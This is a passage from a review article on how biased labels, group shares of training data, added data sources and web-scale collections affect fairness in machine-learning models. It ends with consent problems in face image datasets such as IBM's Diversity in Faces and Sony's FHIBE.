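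*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) reports a similar experiment with medical images, in which 25% of one group's positive cases were mislabelled and the models were tested on correct labels. There was no statistically significant loss of accuracy where a model's score for recognising the group was below 0.9. Above that level, accuracy fell for the mislabelled group and stayed roughly the same for the other. This threshold is only a rough guide, since mislabelling 20% of positives significantly widened the gap between groups in the Fitzpatrick17k dataset, where the score was 0.89.

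Weak proxies can also make a damaged model look fair. In the COMPAS data, mislabelling every Black defendant who did not reoffend barely changed the gap between groups, but the share of non-reoffenders the model correctly identified fell from 68% to 7% for Black defendants and from 85% to 22% for white defendants. Another type of model, a support vector machine, identified none in either group, so its gap was zero. Judging a remedy by the gap alone could therefore miss such failures.

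If most of the missing records are positive, their absence can have much the same effect as wrong labels. Suppose 200 of B's 1,000 patients are ill. If 90% of the sick patients' records are missing, B's recorded disease rate falls to 2.4%. If those records are instead kept but labelled healthy, it falls to 2%. Wrong labels distort the estimates more for patients at high risk. For a patient with a true risk of 95%, the estimate drops to about 66% when positive records are missing and to 9.5% when they are mislabelled.

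*On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias* (Sharma, Deshpande and Ratn, 2023) tested both under-representation and mislabelling. It removed a group's positive and negative records at 100 combinations of rates, and separately tried ten levels of mislabelling. Ordinary logistic regression stayed relatively stable throughout, and was often fairer than methods designed for fairness. This need not contradict the large effects of mislabelling in the table, because logistic regression was being compared with fairness methods whose results varied greatly, and the main example was COMPAS, where weak proxies keep the gap from growing. Reweighing, which makes the recorded rate of positives equal across groups, was also among the stable methods.

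### Whether to leave out a badly labelled group

Ceccon and colleagues claim that when a group's labels are even slightly biased, it may be better to leave the group out of training. The table gives the percentage of the group's actual positive cases that the model found.

| Data set and group | Unaltered | 20% of positives mislabelled | Group left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, women | 53 | 40 | 41 |
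| Adult, unmarried people | 29 | 22 | 37 |
| COMPAS, Black defendants | 68 | 55 | 72 |
| Crime, non-white | 57 | 50 | 63 |
| Folktables, non-white | 79 | 77 | 78 |
| German credit, aged 25 or under | 82 | 78 | 85 |
| NIH chest X-rays, women | 44 | 40 | 39 |
| Fitzpatrick17k, dark skin | 61 | 53 | 58 |

Leaving the group out did better than including it with biased labels in seven of the eight rows, but several of the differences are tiny. The paper itself compares the two using the equal opportunity gap. Leaving the group out narrowed that gap on average in six rows, but in five of those the average change was smaller than its standard deviation. For Crime, the average change was 11 points, with a standard deviation of 17.

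That comparison also seems to contain errors. Omitting a group removes its labels too, so the result should be the same whether or not those labels were biased. The paper's separate results therefore imply that omission narrowed the gap by 3 points for the NIH X-rays and 5 for COMPAS, but the comparison shows it widening by 3 and 2 points, respectively.

The one clear case is unmarried people in Adult, for whom omission narrowed the gap by 13 points. But omission helped them even when the labels were unaltered, so biased labels cannot be the whole reason. Only 7% of unmarried people in Adult have high incomes, compared with 45% of married people. A model trained only on married people probably predicts high incomes more often, and so correctly identifies more of the unmarried people who have them. It may also wrongly predict high incomes for more of the unmarried people who don't, and the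 equal opportunity gap does not include those errors.

Where a group's own records are useful, correcting their labels works better than leaving the group out. For women in the Adult dataset, correct labels raise the share found from 40% to 53%, while leaving women out raises it only to 41%. Ceccon and colleagues warn against using their results to justify neglecting inclusion efforts. Their evidence supports checking a group's labels before adding its records and gives little reason to discard a group.

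### Wrong labels in small and large groups

The effect of wrong labels also depends on the size of the group that has them. Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, trained a model to recognise dense breast tissue in mammograms. They grouped the images by scanner manufacturer, which a model could recognise perfectly. They then changed the label from dense to not dense for 30% of one group's patients in the second-densest of four categories.

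The researchers turned the model's scores into decisions using the cut-off that gave a 10% false alarm rate on validation data. They did this once with sound validation labels and once with labels biased in the same way as the training data. The table gives the percentage of dense cases in the mislabelled group that the model found. In the last row, the group is a random third of the images, so no model can recognise which images belong to it.

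| Mislabelled group | Share of images | Sound training labels | Biased training, sound validation | Biased training and validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fujifilm | 2.7 | 92.3 | 75.0 | 72.8 |
| GE | 8.3 | 91.4 | 78.0 | 72.6 |
| Hologic | 89.0 | 91.5 | 89.8 | 51.8 |
| Random third | 33.3 | 91.6 | 91.0 | 82.6 |

The small groups lost 13 to 17 points even when the validation labels were correct. All groups shared one cut-off, and the far more numerous Hologic images largely determined it. The wrong labels had lowered the scores of dense cases from the mislabelled scanner, so many of those cases fell below the cut-off.

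When the Hologic images had the wrong labels, choosing the cut-off with correct validation labels undid nearly all the harm. With biased validation labels, the model found barely half of the dense Hologic cases. Many of these cases were mislabelled "not dense", so detecting them counted as a false alarm, and the researchers had to raise the cut-off to keep the recorded false alarm rate at 10%. Detection in the other two groups was also 8 or 9 points lower than with correct validation labels, although their own labels were right.

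A developer who can check only some labels should therefore probably start with the validation and test data. Correcting those labels can fix the model's results for a large group by improving the cut-off, but a small group may need its own cut-off or corrected training labels. The experiment grouped the data by scanner and tested only one rate of mislabelling, so these effects may be larger or smaller for groups of people.

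### Conflicting results on chest X-rays

Larrazabal and colleagues had earlier found that the share of women mattered in the same NIH collection. They trained networks on sets of 48,568 images, of which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% were of women. Models did worse on whichever sex was missing from training, and they still did significantly worse on a sex that made up a quarter of the images than when it made up half. However, models trained on a balanced set did about as well on each sex as models trained only on that sex.

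In *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) repeated the analysis with one image per patient, because some patients had more than 100. The share of women in the training data strongly affected the results for some diseases but did not explain all the gaps between men and women. For pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), models tested on the NIH images did better on men even when all the training images showed women. Models tested on CheXpert, another large collection, did better on women. Models trained on either collection had a large gap only when tested on NIH images, which suggests that something about those images or their labels was responsible.

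Wrong labels may be part of the explanation. A text-mining program extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and such programs can label "no change from previous" as "no finding", even if the patient was ill before. Weng and colleagues found that models did considerably better when the image chosen for each patient showed a recorded disease, if one was available. They took this as evidence that many of the "no finding" labels were wrong, especially in the NIH collection.

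The same doubt applies to the NIH results of Ceccon and colleagues, who also used one image per patient. They added no errors to their test data, but the original labels may already overlook more disease in one sex. If so, the 1-point gap in the first table is not the true gap.

### When a group's share matters

In a study first released in December 2025 and later revised, Alloula and colleagues tried to explain why a group's share of the training data matters in some cases and not in others. They fine-tuned models on sets of constant size, varying one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points, and fitted a straight line to each group's accuracy against its share. The slopes ranged from 0 to 0.14, where 0.14 means that accuracy on a group rises by 14 percentage points as its share goes from 0% to 100%. The table gives some of the slopes in percentage points, averaged over the two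 groups in each division.

| Task | Division into groups | Whole model fine-tuned | Last layer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs | Front or side view | 3.4 | 0.1 |
| Fluid around the lungs | Portable or fixed scanner | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Fluid around the lungs | Men or women | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Fluid around the lungs | White or non-white | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Skin cancer | Source of the image | 12.9 | 2.0 |
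| Skin cancer | Men or women | 5.8 | 0.4 |
| Skin cancer | Under or over 50 | 4.9 | −1.1 |
| Toxic comments | Mention of sexual orientation or none | 9.4 | 0.0 |
| Toxic comments | Mention of race or none | 3.7 | 0.4 |

The shares of men and women in the training data hardly affected accuracy in the X-ray task, but they did in the skin task. The slope of 5.8 there means that raising women's share from 10% to 50% would improve accuracy on women by about 2.3 points. Accuracy on men would fall by about as much, because the total number of images is fixed and women's images would replace men's.

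Alloula and colleagues first tested three familiar explanations. A group's share of the data might matter more if the group was scarce in the earlier training data, if the original model did badly on it, or if it had few positive or few negative labels. None predicted the slopes consistently across the data sets, but the second and third predicted them very well for toxic comments, so they may still matter for some tasks.

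Their own explanation is the latent separation hypothesis. A network turns each input into a list of numbers, called its representation, and the last layer classifies the input from that list. If sick men and sick women have similar representations, and so do healthy men and healthy women, the last layer can learn to classify women from examples of men. Otherwise, the model needs examples of both.

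In a test with handwritten digits, half of them red and half green, a model had to tell odd digits from even ones. Colour is irrelevant to this task, so a model fine-tuned only on red digits also did well on green ones. But a model fine-tuned only on digits below five did badly on the higher ones, because learning that 3 is odd does not help it classify 7. The measured separation between low and high digits was about twice that between red and green.

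The measure of separation is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Under the hypothesis, slopes should be steeper where the distance is larger. When Alloula and colleagues fine-tuned whole models or trained them from scratch, the correlation between distance and slope ranged from 0.33 to 0.93. Each data set had only about five to ten divisions to compare, so the individual correlations are imprecise.

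### The theorem and its limits

Alloula and colleagues prove one part of the hypothesis. Suppose two models share the same representation but have last layers trained on different mixes of groups. If the distance between the groups is at most ε for people with the same label, then for either group *g*

| accuracy₁(*g*) − accuracy₂(*g*) | ≤ 2ε + | accuracy₁ − accuracy₂ |,

where accuracy is the average of the rates for positives and negatives, and the terms without *g* refer to everybody. The proof works by comparing each group with the whole population. A small ε means that a group's representations are distributed almost like everyone's, so each model's accuracy on the group is within ε of its overall accuracy. Comparing two models allows that difference twice. If ε is 0.03 and the models' overall accuracies differ by 1 point, changing the mix can alter a group's accuracy by at most 7 points.

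The theorem shows that a group's share of the data cannot matter much when separation is low. Because it sets only an upper limit, it does not show that share matters when separation is high. It is also of little use for groups that a model serves badly. By the same reasoning, when ε is small, a single model's accuracy on the two groups can differ by no more than ε, so the theorem rules out a large effect of share mainly where the accuracy gap is already small.

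Its ε is also hard to measure. The researchers calculated the distance separately for each number in the representation and averaged the results. Two groups can look alike on each number but differ in how the numbers combine, so the average can be much too low. Small samples push the estimate up. In the skin data, even random groups had a distance above 0.25, which makes the theorem's limit more than 50 points, too high to be useful.

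Alloula and colleagues tested whether the separation between groups' representations makes a model sensitive to each group's share of the data. They trained an X-ray model with a penalty that pushed the representations together. As they had predicted, the average slope fell from 1 point to zero. But overall accuracy fell much more, from 79.4% to 73.7%, so the penalty may have flattened the slope by removing information the model needed.

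The practical advice is more persuasive. In a case study, the researchers measured the separation between groups in two large models that had been trained on more than a million images but not yet fine-tuned. Scanner type and view separated the images more than age, ethnicity and sex did. As predicted, balancing the fine-tuning data by scanner type or view raised the groups' average accuracy by about 3 points, while balancing by sex or race had little effect. A hospital could make the same measurement before deciding which patients or images to collect.

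This advice depends on how the groups were chosen. Even if the share of non-white patients in the data does not matter, the share of one ethnic group within that category might, because that group may be much smaller and more distinct. Alloula and colleagues warn that others could misuse their results to avoid investing in data for marginalised groups.

Low separation also gives no protection against wrong labels. A network trained to recognise sex in chest X-rays does so almost perfectly, yet women's share of the training data barely affects models that detect fluid around the lungs. When the labels are accurate, the patient's sex is of little use in detecting the fluid. If the labels miss disease in women, sex helps to predict the label, and training can increase the separation. Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) found such an increase in models that outline objects in images, in *Towards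 Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*. Low separation in an existing model therefore does not show that biased labels in new data would be harmless.

### Collecting more records with biased labels

Adding records can make a model less fair even as the measured gap between groups shrinks. Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022) showed this in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* by giving each person two labels, a recorded one that the model learned from and one for what the developer wanted to know. They tried five ways of choosing which examples to label next, including the adaptive sampling of Abernethy and colleagues.

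For the Adult dataset, the researchers imagined an employer who uses having a high income as a stand-in for deserving one. About 31% of the men and 11% of the women have high incomes. To create a second set of labels for who deserves a high income, the researchers changed the labels of randomly chosen women from negative to positive until the rates for men and women were equal. They started with ten labelled people and added up to 200 more, one at a time. With a method designed to improve fairness, the accuracy gap shrank when measured on the recorded labels but grew when measured on the second set.

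Which group the model served worse depended on the measurement. A model that predicts a low income for every woman is right for 89% of them by the recorded labels but only 69% by the second measurement, so women looked better served on the recorded labels. Adaptive sampling draws new examples from the group with the worse results, so based on those labels it would collect more data on men.

This simulation probably exaggerates the harm. Li and colleagues chose the women at random, so nothing in the records distinguishes them from other women, and even a model trained on the second labels would have been poor at identifying them.

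Their other experiment used real judgements of whether 1,471 Twitter posts were offensive. For each post, they took the label from the available crowd worker who was most biased against African American English and compared it with a majority vote by workers who had instructions to consider context. As they added posts, the gap between dialects approached zero on the biased labels but widened on the majority-vote labels. They describe this as a worst case because a real project would seldom rely on the most biased worker for every post.

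How best to correct labels depends on why they are wrong. Li and colleagues distinguish three kinds of error: labels that record the wrong thing, such as health costs instead of illness, faulty measurements, and prejudiced human judgements. Pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen through the skin, missed low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. A blood test would help correct this error, but asking more doctors to read the same oximeter would not. A second opinion is more useful when the error comes from one person's judgement.

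Without any sound labels, a developer can only look for warning signs. Parikh and colleagues train a model on part of the data, apply it to the rest, and count the examples where a confident prediction differs from the label. If these examples are concentrated in one group and the labels mostly differ in the same direction, the group's labels may be biased. The model can also be wrong, particularly if it learned the same bias, so the count can only help an expert decide where to look first.

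### What remains of the case for collection

New records could still be useful despite the results of these experiments. Alloula and colleagues replaced one group's records with another's, whereas a developer who collects new data also keeps the old records. A slope of zero means that a record from A improves the model's performance on B as much as a record from B does, and both might improve it a lot. In the formula from Rolf and colleagues, the part of B's error that depends on the total number of records could still be large, and adding records from any group would reduce it.

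Ceccon and colleagues reduced the amount of data but never increased it, so their results don't show whether models trained on Fitzpatrick17k would work better for people with dark skin if it had ten times as many photographs of them. Their linear models also have little capacity to learn patterns particular to a small group, however many examples they are given.

Developers need a group's records for testing even when those records add little to training. Ceccon and colleagues recommend prioritising evaluation when carefully labelled records are scarce.

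### An experiment that would settle the question

A direct comparison would vary both the number of records and the quality of their labels. Researchers could keep 9,000 chest X-rays from group A and train models with 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 or 8,000 from group B. Each set would have two versions, one with the hospital's original labels for group B and one with labels corrected by a panel of radiologists. The additional patients should be newly recruited, because records held back from an old collection come from the same scanners and doctors.

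The researchers would also need to compare checking labels with recruiting patients at equal cost. If checking a label costs a quarter as much as recruiting a patient, checking all 1,000 of B's records costs the same as adding 250 new ones. If the 1,000 checked records produced a better model than 4,000 unchecked ones, the money should clearly go to the labels. If models trained on checked and unchecked records improved equally as B grew, the money would be better spent on recruitment.

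The answer may well differ between groups, so the comparison should include one group that the model represents separately and one that it does not. For each, the researchers should report missed cases and false alarms in both groups, as well as the gap between them, with cut-offs chosen on both the original and the corrected labels.

The test patients need diagnoses from a more reliable source than the X-ray report, such as a CT scan. If two models each find about 65% of disease cases and differ by 3 percentage points, researchers would need roughly 4,000 sick patients from each group for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would need fewer if they tested every model on the same patients instead of different ones.

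## Whether data from other sources help the group they are meant for

A hospital that has already used all its records of patients from group B cannot quickly collect more. It can ask another hospital for records, just as a developer short of photographs may get them from another country or website. This enlarges the sample but also increases distribution shift, because the other hospital may treat different patients, use different machines or record diagnoses differently. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) named this trade-off in *The Data Addition Dilemma*.

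Suppose a hospital wants to estimate the death rate among its patients from group B, which is really 10%, and has records of 100 of them. The estimate will typically be off by about 3 percentage points. Adding 50 patients from a hospital where the rate is 14% reduces the typical error slightly, to 2.9 points, because a larger sample reduces chance variation. Adding 1,000 such patients raises it to 3.8 points, because the estimate then mostly reflects the other hospital's rate. *The Value of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022) reports the same pattern in image classifiers, where outside examples reduced errors on the target data up to a certain number, after which adding more increased them.

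### Additions between twelve hospitals

Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, tested adding data from other sources, using intensive care records from 12 American hospitals. For each hospital, they trained a model on 1,000 of its patients and tested it on 400 others. They then added 1,000 patients from a second hospital, retrained the model and tested it again on the first hospital's patients. As a control, they also tried adding 1,000 more patients from the first hospital instead.

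The table shows each group's average change in accuracy, in percentage points, after the best, median and worst additions. Recalibration, explained later in this section, corrects the model's probabilities after training.

| Group | Recalibrated | Best addition | Median addition | Worst addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients | No | +4.2 | +0.6 | −4.1 |
| Black patients | Yes | +3.4 | +1.5 | −5.9 |
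| White patients | No | +2.3 | +0.7 | −3.4 |
| White patients | Yes | +2.8 | +2.2 | +1.2 |
| Other patients | No | +6.1 | +1.2 | −3.4 |
| Other patients | Yes | +8.7 | +0.1 | −13.0 |

For Black patients, the worst addition hurt results about as much as the best one improved them, and the median addition had little effect. Adding more patients from the same hospital generally helped, but was not usually the best choice. Overall accuracy did not reliably predict the results for each group. At one hospital, every addition improved accuracy overall and for Black and White patients, but nearly all of them lowered it for patients in the "Other" category.

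Some of the gap between the best and worst results is probably due to chance, because each is the most extreme of about a dozen results from small test sets. If chance alone typically moved a group's accuracy by 2.5 points, the best of 12 additions with no real effect would still seem to raise it by about 4 points, and the worst would seem to lower it by as much. At two of the hospitals, fewer than 2% of patients are Black. A test set of 400 would include six or seven Black patients, so one changed prediction would move the group's accuracy by around 15 points.

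The groups are even smaller in the second data set, MIMIC-IV, which holds records from a Boston hospital. Tan and colleagues treated its elective, emergency and urgent admissions as three sources. The urgent category has 746 patients, of whom 17 are Black, 16 Hispanic and 12 Asian. Adding emergency patients to the urgent ones lowered accuracy for one group by 4.2 percentage points. This figure appears under Black patients in one appendix table and under Asian patients in another, but in either group it is less than one patient.

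### Choosing a source by share, number or similarity

A developer would like to know which source will help before paying for it. Tan and colleagues tested three plausible rules for choosing one. The first is to choose the source that most increases the group's share of the training data. The second is to choose the source with the most patients from the group, which they tested by adding only those patients. The third is to choose the source whose patients from the group most resemble the target hospital's.

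To measure how similar two hospitals were, they trained a second model to tell which one a patient came from, much as Ceccon and colleagues did to measure proxies. The closer the model's scores are to 0.5, the more alike the hospitals are.

None of the three rules predicted the change in a group's accuracy when the researchers used logistic regression or boosted decision trees. With an LSTM, a neural network that reads a patient's measurements in order, all three predicted the change for Black patients but not for the other groups. The experiments could easily have missed a moderate relationship in groups this small, so share, number and similarity may still matter. But the results show that a hospital choosing a partner by one of these rules could easily make its model worse for the group it wants to help.

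Earlier results on the same 12 hospitals gave more support for using similarity to choose data. Shen and colleagues trained on 1,500 patients from each hospital and judged models mainly by the area under the curve for all patients. Adding one hospital's records raised this area by 0.08 at a second hospital but lowered it by 0.01 at a third. Models tended to do worse at hospitals less similar to the one they were trained at, although the correlation was only −0.30. Differences in the hospitals' mix of ages, sexes and races did not predict the losses.

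At one hospital, adding records from the three most similar hospitals raised the area under the curve from 0.842 to 0.855 but lowered worst-group accuracy from 75.0% to 50.0%. Adding records from the three least similar hospitals instead lowered the area under the curve to 0.826. At another hospital, adding records from the three most similar hospitals raised worst-group accuracy from 58.3% to 83.3%. Shen and colleagues think small samples probably explain the fall in worst-group accuracy, but small samples may equally explain the rise.

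### Mean discrepancy

Tan and colleagues found a closer link between a group's accuracy and its mean discrepancy, the gap between the rate of an outcome that the model predicts and the true rate:

mean discrepancy = | predicted deaths − actual deaths | / number of patients.

Suppose 10 of 100 Black patients die and a model predicts 25 deaths. The mean discrepancy is 15 percentage points. Even if the model correctly identifies all 10 patients who die, the other 15 predictions of death must be wrong, so its accuracy can be no higher than 85%. In general,

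accuracy ≤ 1 − mean discrepancy.

The limit holds because a missed death offsets a false alarm when the two totals are compared, but both count as errors. If the model misses 6 of the 10 deaths and makes 21 false alarms, the discrepancy is still 15 points, but accuracy falls to 73%.

Adding a source can change the discrepancy by changing the death rate in the training data. If a model predicts too many deaths among Black patients, adding records from a hospital with a lower death rate may reduce the number it predicts. When Tan and colleagues compared different additions, those that lowered a group's mean discrepancy also tended to raise the model's accuracy for that group, at least for the minority groups.

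This relationship is largely arithmetic. When nearly all of a model's errors are false alarms, the discrepancy and the error rate are almost equal, so they rise and fall together. A low discrepancy does not guarantee good predictions. If 10 of 100 patients die and a model predicts 10 deaths but picks the wrong patients, it has no discrepancy and an accuracy of 80%.

Accuracy is a doubtful goal when deaths are rare. In the example, a model that predicts no deaths is right for 90% of patients, which makes it more accurate than the model that predicts every death but also raises 15 false alarms. Adding data from a source with few deaths could therefore raise accuracy for a group while making the model miss more of the patients in danger. Developers who choose sources by their effect on accuracy should also check how many deaths the model correctly predicts in each group.

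Tan and colleagues propose training a model with each candidate source and keeping the source that most reduces the target group's mean discrepancy. This method requires a training run for every candidate and either the target group's outcomes or its overall death rate. It is more useful to a hospital that knows only the death rate, because a hospital that knows each patient's outcome could learn more by measuring missed deaths and false alarms directly.

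### Recalibration

Tan and colleagues recalibrated their models with isotonic regression, which adjusts predicted risks to fit actual outcomes in a separate set of patients without reversing how any two patients rank. For example, if 10% of the patients with a predicted risk near 30% died, the method lowers that prediction to about 10%.

Tan and colleagues conclude that choosing the right data matters more than recalibration. They found that the best addition without recalibration did better than the worst addition with it for the overwhelming majority of groups. That comparison favours data selection, because nobody knows which addition is best until they have tested them all. In a fairer comparison, using the median additions, recalibration increased the average gain from 0.6 to 1.5 points for Black patients and from 0.7 to 2.2 for White patients, but reduced it from 1.2 to 0.1 for "Other"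 patients.

They also recommend combining the two methods, saying this improves both the best and the worst outcomes. Their figures support this only for White patients. For the other two groups, recalibration made the worst additions considerably worse.

The recalibration may explain the difference. It applied a single correction to everyone, based on 200 patients drawn from the same mix of hospitals as the training data. With two equal sources, about 100 of those patients would come from the outside hospital, and only a few of the 200 would belong to a small group. The correction would therefore suit White patients best and could carry over the outside hospital's death rate. Recalibrating only on the target hospital's patients would avoid the second problem, but there would still be few patients from a small group.

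### When the hospital becomes a clue

Combining sources can also create a spurious correlation that neither source contains. Suppose hospital A supplies 1,000 chest X-rays, 20% of them from patients with a certain disease, and hospital B supplies 4,000, 2% of them from patients with the disease. A model that can identify which hospital an image came from can start from a risk of 20% for A and 2% for B, then adjust for signs of disease in the image. This improves its average accuracy, because most of B's patients are healthy, but the model now needs much clearer signs to detect the disease in a patient at B.

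Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, tested the effect of adding a second data source, using four public collections of chest X-rays. For each of nine labels, they trained one model on a single collection and another on that collection plus a second. They tested both models on patients from both sources and recorded the lowest accuracy among four groups, the sick and healthy patients from each source. Adding the second source lowered this worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons, even though the added images came from one of the hospitals used in the test.

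In 37 of those 47 cases, accuracy rose for patients whose diagnosis matched what their hospital would suggest and fell for the others, as we would expect if the models used the hospital as a clue. This clue is also easy to find, since a network shown only the central 8 by 8 pixels of an image could tell two of the collections from the other two 99.6% of the time.

The harm varied by disease. Extra data nearly always helped models detect an enlarged heart, but often made them worse at detecting pneumonia. Compton and colleagues suggest that pneumonia is harder to see, so models rely more on which hospital the image came from. For most diseases, results were worse when the added source had a lower disease rate than the original. The choice of cut-off may explain part of this, since training on more healthy patients lowers every predicted risk, and more sick patients then fall below a fixed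 cut-off.

These groups were defined by hospital and diagnosis, so the experiment does not show what happens to women or Black patients. But if most of group B's records come from a hospital with little recorded disease, a model that uses the hospital to predict disease will miss more disease in group B. The extra records would then harm group B even if all their labels were correct.

One remedy is to equalise the disease rates by discarding healthy patients from the source with the lower rate. In the 47 cases where adding a source had done harm, this balancing improved on the unbalanced combination 45 times, but it beat training on the original hospital alone only 33 times. In the other 14 cases, the second source was better left out. In the 61 cases where adding a source had helped, balancing made the combined model worse 26 times, probably because it discarded useful data.

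### Larger collections from the web

Developers of models that connect pictures with text gather much of their data from the web, where they can nearly always find more. CLIP, the best-known model of this kind, learns to match pictures with captions and can then label a new picture by choosing the caption that fits best. LAION, a family of public data sets used to train such models, grew from 400 million picture-caption pairs to more than 2 billion in English.

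In *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) ran samples of captions from both collections through a hate-speech detector and found that the rate of hateful content was nearly 12% higher in the larger one. In a follow-up, *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) compared models of the same design trained on each collection. The models had to assign one of eight labels, such as "human being" or "criminal", to standardised photographs of 597 people.

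With more data, the larger models became 65% more likely to label Black men as criminals and 69% more likely to label Latino men that way. In the smaller models, these probabilities fell by 20% and 47%. The result for larger models comes from only one design. Seven of the eight labels were also offensive, so the test exaggerates how often such labels would appear in ordinary use. Still, the test shows that the same additional data can increase bias in one model and reduce it in another.

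Other studies link bias to the contents of the training data. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and Wilson, 2025) compared 131 CLIP models trained on 26 data sets and found that the choice of data set predicted social bias better than any other decision made before or during training. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) labelled the apparent sex and ethnicity of people in the smaller LAION collection. How often men and women appeared alongside particular words predicted 60% to 70% of the gender bias in models trained on that collection. If new web pages repeat these associations, there is no reason to expect that adding them will reduce the bias.

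A larger dataset can still help groups that are rare on the web. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) compared training on 100 billion image-text pairs with training on a random tenth of them, using the same amount of computation. The larger set brought little benefit on common Western tests but clear gains in rarely used languages. Accuracy in identifying where photographs of household life were taken rose from 35.9% to 41.7% in one test.

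The gains did not extend to every kind of unfairness. Given a random picture and a choice between "male" and "female", the models still chose "male" about 85% of the time, and they associated occupations with men or women as strongly as before. The researchers report that accuracy gaps between groups narrowed. The gaps between regions of the world did narrow, but the gap between rich and poor households narrowed only slightly in two of the three model sizes and widened in the third.

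A larger comparison suggests that both the amount of data and how it is selected matter. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 models on the CelebA hair task and on UrbanCars, where both the background and a nearby object can mislead a model about the type of car. Models trained on more data tended to have higher worst-group accuracy on both. On UrbanCars, models trained on about 2 billion carefully selected image-text pairs averaged 78.7% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered set of similar size.

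Sarridis and colleagues attribute this 25-point difference to selection alone, but the models trained on the two sets also differed in other ways. On CelebA, the same two sets gave nearly equal results, 78.0% and 77.7%. Careful selection may therefore protect against misleading backgrounds without making a model fairer to groups of people.

### When to leave a source out

Leaving out a whole source is a simpler form of removal than scoring individual examples. A developer can train the model with and without the source and compare the results on people from the target group.

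The case for leaving a source out is strongest when its outcome rate differs greatly from the target group's, the model can easily recognise the source, and balancing the rates does not undo the harm to the model's performance. A hospital could check the first two conditions before training a new diagnostic model. But in the X-ray results on enlarged hearts, outside data helped despite large differences in disease rates, so these signs are a reason to test a source rather than reject it.

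Testing whether a new source helps a group takes more patients than most of these studies had. If the source corrected 7% of the predictions for the group and made another 3% wrong, accuracy would rise by 4 percentage points. A hospital would need about 490 test patients from that group for an 80% chance of detecting the gain. With 11 possible sources, trying every combination would take 2,048 training runs, while adding one source at a time and keeping the best each round would take at most 66. Either way, the best result will be partly due to chance, so the hospital should confirm it on patients who were not used to choose the sources.

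A source that looks unsuitable may contain many people from the group a developer needs more data on. In the study by Shen and colleagues, hospital 199 had only 42 Black patients. Hospital 443, one of the three hospitals least similar to it, had 1,352, about a quarter of all the Black patients in the 12 hospitals. A developer who chose sources by overall similarity would therefore have left out the largest source of records from Black patients.

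The same problem arises when developers discard web pages by language. *No Filter* (2024) compared a model trained on a billion English image-text pairs with one trained on a billion pairs from around the world, after filtering both sets for quality. The English model scored slightly higher on ImageNet, 67.0% against 66.3%, so a developer who tested only on ImageNet would have left out the rest of the world's data. The worldwide model was better at recognising household objects from different countries, 48.3% against 46.1%, and landmarks, 30.7% against 28.2%.

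## What each remedy costs in consent, privacy and legal exposure

An existing dataset may contain the records of group B that the training data lacks, but the people in it may not want a developer to use their records. Collecting new data burdens the group with the highest error rate most, because that group's records are the missing ones. Its members give up time and privacy before anyone knows whether the model will improve for them.

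### Face images without proper consent

In January 2019, IBM released Diversity in Faces, a set of nearly a million Flickr photographs annotated with descriptions of each person's appearance, to help make face recognition fairer. IBM created it because light-skinned people and men dominated the existing collections, according to *IBM Diversity in Faces*, a history of the data set.

Photographers had uploaded the pictures under Creative Commons licences, which allow others to reuse them without a fee. Fortune's *Millions of Flickr Photos Were Scraped to Train Facial Recognition Software* (2019) reports that IBM did not get express consent from the photographers or the people in the pictures. The licences cover only the photographers' copyright and don't address the wishes of the people photographed. Axios' *IBM trained facial recognition using Flickr images* (2019) reports that IBM defended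 the project as research to improve accuracy rather than a commercial use.

Some photographers were "surprised and disconcerted" to learn that IBM's annotations of their photographs included facial geometry and skin tone, NBC reporter Olivia Solon wrote (quoted in Santa Clara University's *Diverse Faces, Diverse Lenses*). IBM offered to remove photographs whose owners emailed links to them, but Solon called removal almost impossible in practice. A photographer later led a class action against the company.

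Contractors working for Google asked people directly and had them sign consent forms, but that consent meant little. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Randstad allegedly instructs workers to target people of color* (2019) quotes press reports in which contractors said Google managers told them to approach people with darker skin who might be tempted by a $5 gift card, including students and homeless people. Some contractors called the face scan a "selfie game" or pressed people to sign the consent form without reading it. Google replied that the work was for the face-unlock feature of its Pixel 4 phone and suspended the work, according to The Next Web's *Google exploited homeless black people to develop the Pixel 4’s facial recognition* (2019).

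### What a collection with consent takes

In November 2025, Sony AI, a research division of Sony, released a very different collection, the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE). AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025) describes it as the first public, globally diverse and consent-based set of human images for measuring bias across many vision tasks. It contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people. FHIBE shows what consent requires, but its terms forbid using it to train models, except methods for detecting or reducing bias, so it doesn't show how much such data would improve a model.

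*Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) describes how Sony gathered the benchmark's images. Sony vetted ten data companies, ran trials with six and hired four. The companies had to pay subjects at least the local minimum wage and tell them the pay range in advance. Subjects took their own photographs or submitted old ones, and reported their own age, ancestry and pronouns. Before signing a consent form, they learned that Sony would publish the images and that strangers might misuse them, for example to make deepfakes.

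Subjects can withdraw consent at any time and keep their pay. When someone withdraws, Sony publishes a new version of the dataset without their images and tells everyone who downloaded the old one to delete it. The consent form warns subjects that Sony cannot undo what others have already built with the images.

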